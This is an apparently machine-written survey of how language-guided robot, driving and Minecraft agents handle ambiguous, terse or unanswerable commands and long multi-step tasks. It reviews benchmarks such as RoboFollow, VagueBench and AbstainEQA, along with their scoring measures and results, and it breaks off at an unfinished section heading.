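# How instruction-following agents cope with ambiguous commands and long tasks in open environments

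## What are instruction-following agents, ambiguous commands and long tasks?

An instruction-following agent is a system that carries out commands given in ordinary language by acting in an environment. The environment may be a real kitchen, a simulated one or a video game, and the agent may be a robot arm, a household robot on wheels or a character in Minecraft. Two difficulties recur in research on these agents. People give short, incomplete commands because they expect the listener to fill in the rest. Many of the tasks people want done also take a long series of steps, and an early mistake can ruin the result.

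All these agents run the same loop. The agent receives a command and an observation, such as a camera image. It chooses an action, the action changes the world, a new observation comes in, and the agent chooses again until it stops or runs out of time. Researchers call the rule that does the choosing a policy, and write it as

π(action | observations, command)

which reads: the probability of each possible action, given the observations and the command. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, spell out the version for robots. The observations are images from one or more cameras plus the positions of the robot's own joints, and the output is usually a "chunk" of several future actions. Nothing in the formula guarantees that the command does any work: if a scene leaves only one likely task, a network can get the action right from the images alone.

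An open environment is a world with many possible goals, objects and events, which the agent sees only in part and whose designers did not fix one path to success. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares physical environments like this with computer software. A robot sees less of its surroundings, cannot reliably simulate what an action will do, often cannot reverse it, has to act while the world keeps changing, and may be unable to check that the action worked. In *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of simulated household chores, an agent told to wash an apple and put it in the refrigerator can make the task impossible by slicing the only apple in the kitchen, which cannot be undone.

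### Four kinds of agent

The most direct design is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a command straight into motor actions. Its builders start with a vision-language model, which has learned to interpret pictures from web images and text, and train it further on recordings of robots at work, so that knowledge from the web carries over to the robot. Kadam and Parsa note that most VLAs process only the current moment, which is awkward for a robot that needs to remember which cupboards it has already searched. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, describes a VLA extended with a short visual memory. This model predicts 50 motor commands at a time, each made up of 23 numbers. The robot carries out at most the first 32, about one second of movement, and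 then looks again.

A planner-and-skills agent divides the labor. A language model splits the task into subtasks and calls a separate controller for each, so the policy becomes a product of two:

π(subtask | images so far, command) × π(actions | current images, joint positions, subtask)

*Physical AI* (2026), another survey, divides the work between a planner, which selects skills or subgoals, and a policy, which selects actions. One example in Kadam and Parsa's survey is Hi Robot, in which the planner takes open-ended requests and live corrections from the user and passes short phrases to a VLA, which controls the motors. The VLA never receives the original command, so if the planner turns "the blue cup" into "the cup", the color is lost.

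Some systems blur the line. In the Shanghai system, a language model watches over the learned controller and steps in when something goes wrong, but the controller keeps the full command throughout. (The system's "correction code" is a learned signal inside the network and has nothing to do with programming.)

A code-writing agent is a language model that acts by writing and running short programs and reading what they return. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one called RAX. RAX receives color images, depth maps and force readings through a programming interface, and writes Python programs that find the objects, plan the movement and drive the robot. When a program cannot handle a situation, it raises an error that returns control to the language model, which revises the code.

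The same approach works in games. Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026) describes how agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon played Minecraft. An agent writes a short program, for instance to walk to some coordinates and mine all the iron nearby. It reads the result, which may be its position, health, what it found or an error message, and then writes the next program. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*, the agents received text but no pictures, and their software library reported where blocks and creatures were.

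That is a considerable advantage over an agent that plays from the screen with keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (2025) presents Google DeepMind's agent of this type. It sees 720p video frames and controls 96 keyboard keys, mouse clicks and mouse movements, with no access to the game's internal state. It has to find the iron from pixels and steer there, so successes in Minecraft are not equivalent across the two designs.

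### Five kinds of unclear command

A terse command leaves out helpful detail but still has only one sensible reading. *VagueBench* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,303 pairs of long and terse commands. In one pair, "Heat up the bread with the microwave" becomes "heat the bread"; in another, the terse version of "take the cup from the fridge" leaves out the fridge. Human annotators had to agree unanimously that both versions meant the same thing and that the terse one was unambiguous in the given scene. An agent that receives such a command should act on it, because asking a question would only waste the user's time.

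An ambiguous command has two or more plausible readings that call for different actions. Usually the ambiguity is in what a word refers to, as when a user says "bring me the mug" and there are three mugs on the counter. If the mugs are identical and clean, the command is not ambiguous in this sense, because any of them will do. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) also requires that the difference matter, defining an instruction as ambiguous if it leaves the agent to choose between hazardous guesswork and a request for clarification. The verb can be ambiguous too. "Deal with the cup" might mean setting it upright, moving it or throwing it away. It is often sensible for the agent to look first, since two of the three mugs may turn out to be dirty. If looking does not settle the matter, the agent needs to ask a clarifying question, which is a question to the user that helps it choose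 between readings.

Sometimes a command leaves out a detail that the agent cannot find by looking around. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples "Move that over there", said without a gesture or any earlier conversation, and "Hand me my favorite drink", said to a robot that knows nothing of the user's tastes. Only the user knows the missing detail, so the agent has to ask. There is some evidence that missing and ambiguous information are separate problems. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of language-model agents, compared the two and found that missing information lowered success more.

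A command with a false premise assumes something untrue, as "Turn off the monitor" does when the monitor is already off. Yeke and colleagues use the label only for cases like this, where the requested state already holds. They classify "Give me the rubber duck", in a room without a duck, as a missing referent. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which deals with robots that answer questions about a room, uses a broader sense that covers any assumption the evidence contradicts. The broader sense is more useful here because the agent should respond to both kinds of command in the same way, by declining and saying why. It should not fetch a different object instead. But it should not decline too early either. Yeke and colleagues work with still images, where an object outside the picture counts as absent. A robot that can open drawers should look in a few before reporting that there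 is no duck.

Finally, a command can state a goal clearly but leave out steps needed to reach it, called hidden prerequisites. For example, "Put a hot potato slice on the counter" does not mention that the agent must find a knife, find a potato and cut it. In *MineExplorer*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) build Minecraft tasks with hidden prerequisites. Each task has a dependency graph showing which steps must come before others, and the command omits some of these steps. The agent has to plan the missing steps itself, because asking the user about them would be tiresome and following the command literally would fail.

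The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. Qu and colleagues count "cut the bread" as a terse version of "pick up the knife, cut the bread", though the short command omits a prerequisite, picking up the knife. Ju and colleagues distinguish hidden prerequisites by effort: walking to a visible target does not count as one, while preparing a required tool does. By that criterion, "cut the bread" is terse if a knife is lying next to the loaf but a planning problem if the knife is in an unknown drawer. The same words can therefore require different responses in different kitchens, and whether to act, look or ask also depends on the consequences of a wrong guess.

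### What makes a task long

A long task has many dependent subtasks, so an early error can spoil later steps. For example, a robot may recover from a fumbled grasp but hold the object at an angle that makes it impossible to place. Making pour-over coffee is a long task even though it takes the Shanghai robot only about four minutes. The robot has to take a paper filter from a rack, seat it on the rim of the cup and later remove it, and each step depends on the state left by earlier ones. Stirring a pot for half an hour takes more time but is a single subtask.

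Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, stress that such errors can stay hidden until late in a task. A robot can misidentify an object or plan badly at the start, yet every movement looks competent until the failure appears at some later contact. Long tasks differ from tasks that are merely slow because errors can surface late and compound. Ju and colleagues' results illustrate this difference, because they gave every task the same three minutes of game time. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 78% of tasks with a single subgoal and 12% of those that chained four.

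### How to score an attempt

The strictest measure is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent completes the whole task. A partial score is the share of the task's goal conditions that hold at the end of an attempt. Milestone counts instead credit the steps the agent reached along the way. In *RoboQuest* (2026), a benchmark in which robots search for hidden objects, an agent keeps credit for opening a compartment and taking out the object even if it later closes the compartment or drops the object.

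The choice between them can change which agent ranks first. Shridhar and colleagues break the potato task into four conditions: a potato is sliced, a slice is hot, a slice is on the counter, and the same slice is both hot and on the counter. Suppose the potato starts on the dining table and three agents make two attempts each. Suppose also that the milestones are these four conditions, and that an agent gets credit for each one as soon as it meets it.

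| Agent | What happens in its two attempts | Success rate | Partial score | Milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One perfect attempt, one in which it achieves nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | Both times it heats one slice and puts a cold one on the counter | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| C | Both times it puts the hot slice on the counter, then carries it off to the sink | 0% | 50% | 100% |

A different agent does best on each measure. A is the better choice for someone who wants lunch. C can do everything except stop, so an engineer might learn more from it.

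Real results also suggest that a high partial score is weak evidence that an agent can finish a task. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated household chores, ranks entries by a partial score called the q-score. On the public tasks of 2025, BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* gives the Robot Learning Collective a q-score of 0.26 and Nvidia's Comet team 0.18, yet Comet completed 14.4% of tasks in full and the Collective 11.2%. (On the held-out tasks, which the teams had not seen, the Collective led narrowly on both measures.) In Ju and colleagues' tasks with several subgoals, GPT-5.4 reached more milestones than GPT-5.2 (43% against 41%) but finished fewer tasks (7.6% against 9.8%). On the single chore of storing food, the Shanghai system averaged a q-score of 0.84 but completed the job only once in ten tries.

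### From ALFRED to 2026

ALFRED is now dated, but it defined the problem for later work. It paired 25,743 written directions with demonstrations that averaged 50 steps. Shridhar and colleagues' first model completed less than 5% of the tasks, compared with 91% for people, and almost none when it was given only the goal without step-by-step directions. Large language models changed the approach. As Huang and colleagues recount, SayCan in 2022 had a language model propose plans and matched them to what the robot's learned skills could do in the scene. Code as Policies had the model write programs, and in 2023 Voyager built up a library of such programs while exploring Minecraft. The same year, RT-2 introduced the term "vision-language-action model" by training a vision-language model to write out robot movements as if they were text. Huang and colleagues criticize the early planners and program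 writers for producing a plan and running it with little chance to learn from what happened. The systems of 2026 revise as they go. RAX rewrites its own programs over many practice episodes, and in October four Gemini agents, told only to defeat the dragon, finished Minecraft after 27 hours. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* quotes Google's researchers as saying that the task involved "thousands of dependent steps".

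## Do robot policies follow the words of an instruction?

A robot can carry out an instruction correctly while making almost no use of its words. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) showed this by training a VLA with every command blanked out, so that it learned from camera images alone. On 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, it succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with the commands.

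The explanation lies in how people collect robot data. An operator usually sets up a scene for one task and then records that task many times. If every recording with a cabinet in view carries the command "open the cabinet", the sight of a cabinet is all the network needs. (Some policies in the BEHAVIOR Challenge never read text at all.)

Lian and colleagues repeated the experiment on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks in four suites. In three suites, each scene nearly always goes with a single task, and the policy without language scored 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0%, compared with 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% for the policy with language. In the fourth, LIBERO Goal, ten tasks share one scene, so a policy cannot tell from the image alone whether to put the bowl in the drawer or on the stove. The policy without language scored 9.8% there, about what it would get by guessing among the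 ten tasks, while the policy with language scored 97.4%.

An inequality captures the difference:

I(command; action | image) ≤ H(command | image)

The left side is the information that the command and the action share beyond what the image gives. The right side is how uncertain the command remains once the image is known. When each scene appears with only one task, the right side is close to zero, so the left side must be too. A policy can then learn to imitate the recordings without using the command.

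Robot policies cannot always guess the task from the image alone. Lian and colleagues also trained an image-only policy on large, varied sets of real recordings and tested it in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the training images. It almost never succeeded, whereas the same architecture trained with commands succeeded 55.2% of the time, so the second policy must have used the commands there. But a high success rate in familiar scenes is weak evidence that a robot follows instructions.

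### RoboFollow and scene entropy

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, built a benchmark in which the picture does not give the task away. They measure this property with what they call scene entropy:

H = −Σ_s p(s) Σ_t p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s)

Here s is a starting scene (the objects, where they stand and what state they are in) and t is a task. The share of training demonstrations that begin in scene s is p(s), and p(t | s) is the share of those that show task t. If every task has the same number of demonstrations, the formula reduces to

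H = Σ_s (K_s / K) log₂ K_s

where K_s counts the tasks that share scene s and K counts all the tasks. A scene with only one task adds nothing, because log₂ 1 = 0.

RoboFollow has 75 tasks in six starting scenes. Four scenes have 16 tasks each, one has seven and one has four. The four large scenes together contribute 64/75 × 4 = 3.413 bits, the scene with seven tasks 7/75 × 2.807 = 0.262 bits, and the smallest 4/75 × 2 = 0.107 bits. The total is 3.782 bits, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 14 equally likely tasks. For LIBERO, Guo and colleagues calculate an average of 0.880 bits, less than the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tasks. LIBERO Goal has 3.322 bits (the base-2 logarithm of ten), while the other three suites have 0.200 or less. This matches the results of Lian and colleagues' image-only policy, which failed on LIBERO Goal and did well on the other three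 suites.

RoboFollow uses a simulated two-armed robot and four families of tasks: spatial relations, object properties, routes and orientations, and simple logic ("not A", or "if A, do B, otherwise C"). Guo and colleagues fine-tuned nine policies on 50 demonstrations of each task, 3,750 in all, and tested them at four levels. A training command might, for example, tell the robot to pick up the block to the right of the red ball.

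- L0 keeps the training scene and the training command.
- L1 keeps the command but swaps objects, so that the red ball, and with it the correct block, is somewhere else.
- L2 keeps the scene but combines familiar words in a new way. "The block to the left of the red cylinder" now picks out the same block as before.
- L3 changes both the scene and the command.

The levels are not ordered by difficulty, and every test requires only movements that appear in the demonstrations. Guo and colleagues split the score into intent and execution. At each stage, a policy earns intent credit for going after the right object, place, route or branch, even if it fumbles, and execution credit for physically completing the stage. A fifth of the score depends on stopping once the task is done.

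The best policy on average was π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Its intent scores, in percent, were:

| Task family | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | L0 with an empty command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 99.1 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 44.9 | 16.0 |
| Object properties | 100.0 | 77.5 | 32.4 | 34.2 | 16.6 |
| Routes and orientations | 85.0 | 66.9 | 30.0 | 42.5 | 6.4 |
| Simple logic | 84.1 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 22.9 | 20.4 |

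On spatial relations, swapping a few objects cut π0.5's intent score from 99.1 to 45.5. Its execution score after the swap (L1) was 43.8, so it nearly always completed the movement when it went for the right block, and its failures came mostly from choosing the wrong block. Six of the other eight policies scored zero on that test. Random choices would sometimes have been right, so a score of zero fits better with policies that reach for the spot where the target stood during training.

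The last column comes from a control in which Guo and colleagues ran π0.5 with an empty command. Its intent score on spatial relations dropped to 16.0, and the policy completed 6.3% of attempts, about the rate it would get by doing the same one of the 16 tasks every time. So π0.5 does use the command in these scenes, unlike the RoboCasa policy, which had little need to. But π0.5 seems to have learned to treat each command as a label for a stored movement.

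In the training data, objects stay in nearly the same places from one demonstration to the next, shifted by a centimeter or two, so a policy can succeed at L0 by learning that "right of the red ball" means a certain spot on the table. High scene entropy forces a policy to use the words without ensuring that it learns what they mean.

The route tasks are an extreme case. In one L2 test, the scene and the desired behavior are the same as in training, but the instruction changes from "avoid passing over the red slab" to "pass over the green slab". Across the L2 route tests, π0.5's completion rate fell from 81.3% to zero, and none of the other policies got above 2%. The test is harsh, since the two instructions are equivalent only under the benchmark's convention that the robot takes one of two routes, but a person who had watched the demonstrations would probably understand the new wording.

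### Remedies that failed

A policy can evidently send the arm to the wrong place even when its vision-language model can locate the right object, so weak models are probably not the full explanation for these failures. Guo and colleagues put 20 questions about the objects in the object-properties scene to the model inside π0.5, and after fine-tuning it answered three correctly. Qwen3-VL, a stronger model of similar size, answered 19 correctly, but a policy they built around it had an intent score of 67.9 at L0 and 6.3 at L1. Even on questions that π0.5's own model answered correctly, about half of the corresponding episodes ended in the wrong action.

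They then trained the Qwen3-VL policy on picture questions and robot movements together so that it would not forget how to interpret language. They tried three sets of questions, but L1 scores stayed below 4, and two of the three versions scored zero at L3.

LangForce, Lian and colleagues' proposed remedy, also fared badly. It trains a policy through two branches. The features that drive the action depend only on the image in one branch, and on both the image and the command in the other. An extra training term rewards action features that help predict the command better than the image alone does. LangForce raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% in Lian and colleagues' own SimplerEnv tests. On RoboFollow's object properties, it scored 65.1 at L0, 6.3 at L1 and zero at L3, no better than the same Qwen3-VL policy without it. Strengthening the statistical link between words and movements may only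 reinforce the policy's use of commands as labels for movements.

Classifier-free guidance lowered π0.5's L0 score from 93.6 to 55.9 at a mild setting and to 43.6 at a stronger one. This technique predicts an action once with the command and once without it, then pushes the action further in the direction of the difference. Guo and colleagues think the score fell because, in a scene with 16 possible tasks, the prediction without a command is a guess, so the difference is mostly noise.

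More data of the same kind helped a little. Doubling the demonstrations from 25 to 50 per task raised π0.5's L3 score from 39.8 to 45.8. Using five phrasings of each command instead of one raised it from 41.5 to 53.0, although the L2 score did not rise steadily. Guo and colleagues did not try the most obvious change, varying the layouts in training while holding other layouts back for the test.

In a small pilot with a real robot arm, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts at commands from its training and in 6 of 40 at new ones. Four of those six successes came from a single command, to pick up the blue cube. The trained and new commands involved different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

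### The same task in other words

Rewording a command can also make robot policies fail, even when the task stays the same. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026), who also worked on RoboFollow, tested three policies on LIBERO-Para. This benchmark takes the ten tasks of LIBERO Goal and rephrases the action, the object or both, while keeping the starting positions and success criteria the same. Over 4,092 episodes, all three policies succeeded much less often than they did with the original wording. VLA-Adapter's success rate fell from 98.2% to 46.8%, SmolVLA's from 72.0% to 4.5%, and π0.5's from 93.0% to 73.6%.

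Yin and Zhang tested whether the policies had failed to recognize the reworded task. They compared the movement each policy predicted for a paraphrase with the movements it predicted for the ten original commands in the same situation. The nearest match was the correct task 94% of the time for π0.5, 68% for VLA-Adapter and 52% for SmolVLA, where chance would give 10%. The predicted movements still contained much of the information about which task was meant, but they were off by enough to fail.

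Yin and Zhang traced the fault in VLA-Adapter by running a command and its paraphrase side by side. Just before the last block of the network that produces actions, they replaced the language model's features for the paraphrase with those for the original. Success rose from 60% to 96%. A policy should recover when it gets back the input it knows, so another of their experiments is more informative. From eight of the tasks, they estimated 32 directions in which rewording tends to shift the features, then removed those directions on the two remaining tasks. Success over 20 episodes rose from 55% to 90%. Rewording apparently shifts the features systematically, in ways that have little to do with which task the user wants, and the action network responds as if the shift were meaningful.

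Their remedy is to encode the command separately from the image with T5, a language model whose weights stay fixed, and to train the action network from scratch on the result. This raised VLA-Adapter's score on paraphrases from 46.8% to 70.9% and SmolVLA's from 4.5% to 49.1%, without any paraphrases in training. Adding T5 without removing the old language route barely changed VLA-Adapter's score (47.3%). π0.5, which was trained on far more varied data, gained only two points.

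These results are milder than RoboFollow's, partly because the task is easier. LIBERO-Para requires a policy to map new phrases onto ten familiar tasks in a familiar layout, which it can do by labeling each phrase with the right task. When Yin and Zhang gave the modified π0.5 the command for a different task, its success at the original one fell from 75.6% to 2.9%, so the words clearly controlled which task it attempted. It is unknown whether their remedy would help when objects move.

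### Instructions about how to act

A user may also want to say how the robot should do something, for example "grasp the carrot by its green end". In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested such guidance on five VLAs, including two (one of them LangForce) designed to strengthen instruction following. They collected failed attempts at simulated pick-and-place tasks and had a vision-language model watch each failure and write a correction of one or two sentences. In a manual check, 44 of 50 corrections fitted the failure. They then reran each attempt from the same start under one of three conditions: a plain retry with a new random seed, the correction added to the command, or an inverted correction with "left" in place of "right".

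Among the three general-purpose VLAs, the retry rescued 28.2% of 390 failures, the correction 12.8% and the inverted correction 11.8%. The retry had an advantage because the corrected runs kept the seed that had already led to failure. Comparing the correction with the inverted correction is fairer, and that difference was not statistically significant for any of the five models.

Advice during the task did not help either. Average success hardly changed when a second model monitored the robot and added a correction only if it detected a failure. Success fell by about 13 points for the general models and 17 for the other two when the second model supplied a new sub-step at every check. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of that advice may have been wrong.

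They suspected the training data because a typical recording pairs one sentence with the whole episode, so the sentence stays the same while the robot reaches, grasps and carries. They kept the recordings and added a sentence for each segment describing how the robot moves there, 272,662 sentences in all. After training on these, the models moved in the direction a correction specified in about 84% of episodes, compared with about 53% for models that had the same amount of training on the original commands. Chance is 50%. This is good evidence that the structure of the data was part of the problem, since the robot movements and the architectures were unchanged.

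The improvement was narrow. Park and colleagues built three tasks in which the robot can tell what to do only from the command: approach a carrot around a barrier that the camera cannot see, grasp a named end of the carrot, or place a spoon on a named half of a towel. Across the five retrained models, all 25 successful runs of the barrier task passed over the barrier. But only 35% of the successful grasping runs and 44% of the successful placing runs followed the instruction, no better than if the robot had ignored it. The added sentences had mostly described directions of motion, which the models learned, and had seldom mentioned parts of objects.

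### When the picture and the command disagree

If a policy leans on the image, an image that points the wrong way should mislead it. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, tested this with a small VLA trained on single movements such as lowering an object or carrying it to the left. They kept the command and the robot's joint readings fixed, changed only the image, and recorded how often the predicted movement went broadly the way the command said. Over 100 cases per condition, the results were:

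| Image shown with the command | Share of movements in the commanded direction |
|---|---|
| The image that belongs to the command | 98% |
| No image | 63% |
| An unrelated image of the same scene | 66% |
| An image from a movement in the opposite direction | 35% |

The figure for "no image" is hard to interpret, because a network always trained with images may behave oddly without them. The last row is stronger evidence because both inputs were ordinary. The image and the command disagreed, and the policy went against the command about two times in three.

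Lin and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance in training. One recording can hold thousands of pairs of images and actions but only one sentence, and each image takes up hundreds of tokens, far more than the sentence. They cut recordings into 33,000 short movements, each with its own description, and train a policy on these without images, either before or alongside the usual training. The version that mixed the two kinds of training raised average success on real-robot tasks by 45 points, to 83.3%, but the comparison was with a policy that had no pretraining. Success on ordinary tasks also does not show that the policy now follows the words when they conflict with the images.

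The same weakness appears outside robot arms. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) placed driving models in scenes where two maneuvers were safe and feasible, such as turning left and going straight, and asked for each in a separate run. In 93.2% of the successful runs in its main simulator tests, the model failed when given the other instruction. A single success is weak evidence that a model follows instructions, because a car that always turns left would satisfy half of the requests in a left-or-straight scene.

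### The case of π0.7

By contrast, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report in *π0.7* that a newer model from Physical Intelligence, whose π0.5 did best in RoboFollow, follows instructions considerably better. In four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training, π0.7 carried out a larger share of the instructions than π0.5 and π0.6 did. The test used 14 scenarios of three to six open-ended instructions each. All three models could handle simple requests such as "pick up the spoon", but π0.7 did better on unusual ones such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate".

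Two of the tests used instructions that went against patterns in the training data. The data showed robots putting trash in the trash bin and dishes in a dish bin, and the researchers asked for the reverse. The data also showed robots moving food from the fridge to the microwave but never back, and the researchers asked for food to be moved from the microwave to the fridge. A policy that repeats what it has usually done in a scene fails these tests, and π0.7 did much better on them than its predecessors.

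Ai and colleagues credit more varied data combined with more detailed prompts. During training, the model receives the overall command, a phrase describing the current sub-step, and labels for the recording's speed, quality and any mistakes. Some examples also include a picture of how the scene should look shortly afterward. The labels let the model learn from clumsy recordings without imitating them when someone asks for good work. To test whether variety matters, they removed the fifth of the data with the most diverse tasks, and performance on new short tasks dropped substantially. Removing a random fifth reduced performance much less.

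While the robot works, a separate image generator can turn the command into a picture of the desired result, and π0.7 then acts on both the command and the picture. The return trip from microwave to fridge depended on these pictures. The system as a whole followed the instruction, but the image generator did much of the interpretation, which makes it harder to say whether the policy itself follows words. This hardly matters to users, but for engineers it suggests that translating words into a picture may be easier than teaching the motor policy to follow them directly.

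The size of the improvement is uncertain because the company compared π0.7 only with its own earlier models in these tests and did not run it with an empty command. The company also cannot say exactly what was new to the model. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives the example of an air fryer. The company had not set out to collect demonstrations of one, but when it looked for the source of the model's skill, it found two of its own recordings involving air fryers and some outside data. Ai and colleagues put success on unfamiliar tasks at 60% to 80%, compared with over 90% for many familiar ones.

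RoboFollow has the opposite limitation, because every policy in it was fine-tuned before the test on a few thousand demonstrations with almost fixed layouts. Guo and colleagues' results therefore can't show whether π0.5 lost the ability to understand "to the right of" during fine-tuning or never had it. The results matter in either case, because people commonly adapt a capable model to one workplace with a modest set of recordings, and they may get similar results.

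It is still unclear whether varied training fixes the problem or only moves it to rarer situations. Researchers could test this directly by running π0.7 on RoboFollow's swapped layouts before and after fine-tuning, with an empty command as a control. They could also fine-tune policies on many layouts and test them on others. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began letting outsiders fine-tune and run its latest models through a beta service, so researchers elsewhere may soon be able to run these tests.

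## What happens when a command is terse, incomplete or ambiguous?

Even an agent that uses every word of a command has to handle what the user left out, and it can err in two opposite ways. Over-guessing means acting on a command that leaves the choice open, as when a robot brings one of three different mugs without asking which. Over-stalling means asking, refusing or doing nothing when the command is clear. Most of the agents discussed here were not trained in when to ask, so their errors reflect their default behavior.

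### Terse commands

VagueBench tests whether agents do as well with terse commands as with longer versions of the same commands. To build it, Qu and colleagues took commands that people had written for ALFRED, had an AI agent estimate how much of each was dispensable, and asked annotators to discard those in which every detail mattered. They then shortened the rest in nine ways, grouped into four categories. Three annotators independently checked each of the 1,303 pairs of original and shortened commands.

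| What the terse version leaves out | Example | Relative drop in success |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the object | "the two earphones" becomes "the earphones" | 48% |
| Details of the procedure | "heat up the bread with the microwave" becomes "heat the bread" | 30% |
| Constraints on the result | "place the cup on the counter next to the microwave" becomes "place the cup next to the microwave" | 47% |
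| Background knowledge | "put the cup back into the fridge" becomes "put the cup back" | 41% |

The drops in the table appear to come from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, whose performance fell the most of the six agents tested. Four of the agents were vision-language models. The other two organized the planning differently, one by writing the plan as a program and the other by alternating between reasoning and acting. The six agents' average success in a household simulator fell from 39.7% on the full commands to 31.8% on the terse ones. The published figure of 19.65% is the average of the six relative drops.

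The agents also produced more empty plans, in which they proposed no action. The average rate rose from 12.4% to 17.9%, and the mean of the six relative increases was 54.10%. An empty plan in response to a clear command is an unhelpful kind of over-stalling, because the agent does not ask the user a question. Leaving out details of the object mostly led to empty plans, while leaving out constraints on the result led to bad plans and almost doubled the number of planning errors. In one case, the full command told the agent to wash a cabbage in the sink. Without "in the sink", the agent tried to use a similar object, such as the faucet.

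Some of the terse commands may have lost details the agent needed. "Cook the tomato in the microwave, put it on the counter by the sink" became "Cook the tomato and place it by the sink", and a person might reasonably use a frying pan instead. The annotators judged such pairs equivalent, but part of the measured drop could still reflect missing information. The drop also grew from 12% for commands shortened in one way to 40% for those shortened in four or more.

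The drop was larger for larger models. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, the relative drop was 4% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 11% for the 32-billion model and 35% for the 72-billion model. The smallest model completed less than 2% of tasks even with full commands, which left little room for a drop, so the comparison depends on the other two. The problem also appeared outside the simulator. Qu and colleagues gave a small robot arm 27 pairs of commands, five times each, and its success rate fell from 78% to 46%.

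To remedy this, Qu and colleagues add three rules to the prompt. The agent should focus on the target object and its intended final state, should not assume attributes or constraints that the command does not mention, and should ignore incidental details unless the task needs them. They report a ×3.36 improvement in robustness, which appears to measure how much the rules narrowed the gap in success between full and terse commands, from 15.1 points to about 4.5. Success on terse commands rose by only about a quarter, from 28.4% to roughly 35.5%. The gap also narrowed because success on full commands fell from 43.5% to 40.0%.

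These models are all old (GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Qwen2.5-VL from early 2025), so the results are weak evidence of how much a current model's performance would drop. More recent models have been tested on commands and questions that an agent should not simply act on.

### Ambiguous and unanswerable requests

People ask robots unanswerable questions quite often. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* reports a study in which 50 people watched videos of rooms and together came up with 500 questions they might ask a robot there. The videos did not contain enough information to answer 32.4% of them. The paper then introduces AbstainEQA, a benchmark that combines 1,636 such questions with 1,636 answerable ones. The right response to an unanswerable question is to abstain, which can mean declining, explaining what is missing or asking for clarification.

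The table shows how often two of the models, and people, abstained when they should have.

| Reason to abstain | Example | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear referent | "What is painted in the picture?" (there are several pictures) | 3.7% | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| Missing information | "Who repaired the stair railing?" | 51.9% | 86.3% | 99.1% |
| Physical action needed | "What is in the cabinet beneath the TV?" | 25.1% | 60.9% | 98.7% |
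| False premise | "Is there room on the round dining table to eat?" (the table is rectangular) | 13.2% | 39.7% | 94.2% |
| Matter of taste | "Is the air conditioner optimally situated?" | 13.4% | 15.1% | 75.2% |
| All | | 22.2% | 42.8% | 91.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the six models overall, at 42.79%, compared with 91.17% for people. It usually detected when the images could not contain the answer, but almost never detected when a question had several possible answers. No model abstained on more than 11% of the questions with an unclear referent. A model can always find something to describe in response to these questions, so nothing stops it from answering.

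The same pattern holds for commands and newer models. Yeke and colleagues gave six models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a total of 6,069 commands that a robot should not carry out as given. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0% of them. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google designed to plan for robots, abstained on 16.5%. Across the six models, they abstained on 41.3% of commands that named an object missing from the picture, but on only 2.6% of commands whose description fitted several objects.

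The 2.6% may slightly overstate the problem. Yeke and colleagues used a program to find objects that fit the same description, and some of these may be so alike that any of them would do. That cannot explain much of the overall result, though. When they sorted GPT 5.4's failures by type, the model had simply picked one plausible target in the largest group (964 cases). In 702 cases it treated an uncertain object as clearly seen, and in 430 it invented one. In another 287, it planned to search for the missing object and then act, which counts as a failure with still images but is often sensible for a robot that can look around.

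Two models got worse at abstaining when they reasoned more. GPT 5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning settings, and in AbstainEQA, Qwen3-VL-32B's abstention rate fell from 31.3% to 21.7% when it reasoned before answering. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning helps a model construct a workaround when it should detect that no valid plan exists.

Unclear questions also affect how an agent moves, and can lead it to waste time without guessing or asking. In AbstainEQA's navigation test, an agent explored a simulated home before it answered. When the researchers replaced clear questions with unclear ones about the same objects, the agent reached the right place in 61.4% of attempts, down from 77.2%, and processed 51 images per question, up from 36. The supplement to *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* breaks down 100 episodes by cause. The agent took a longer path in 20 of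 the 27 episodes where the information was unavailable or the question called for a physical action, apparently because it kept looking for evidence it could not get. It took a shorter path in 18 of the 35 episodes where it was unclear what the question referred to.

### Telling an agent to be careful

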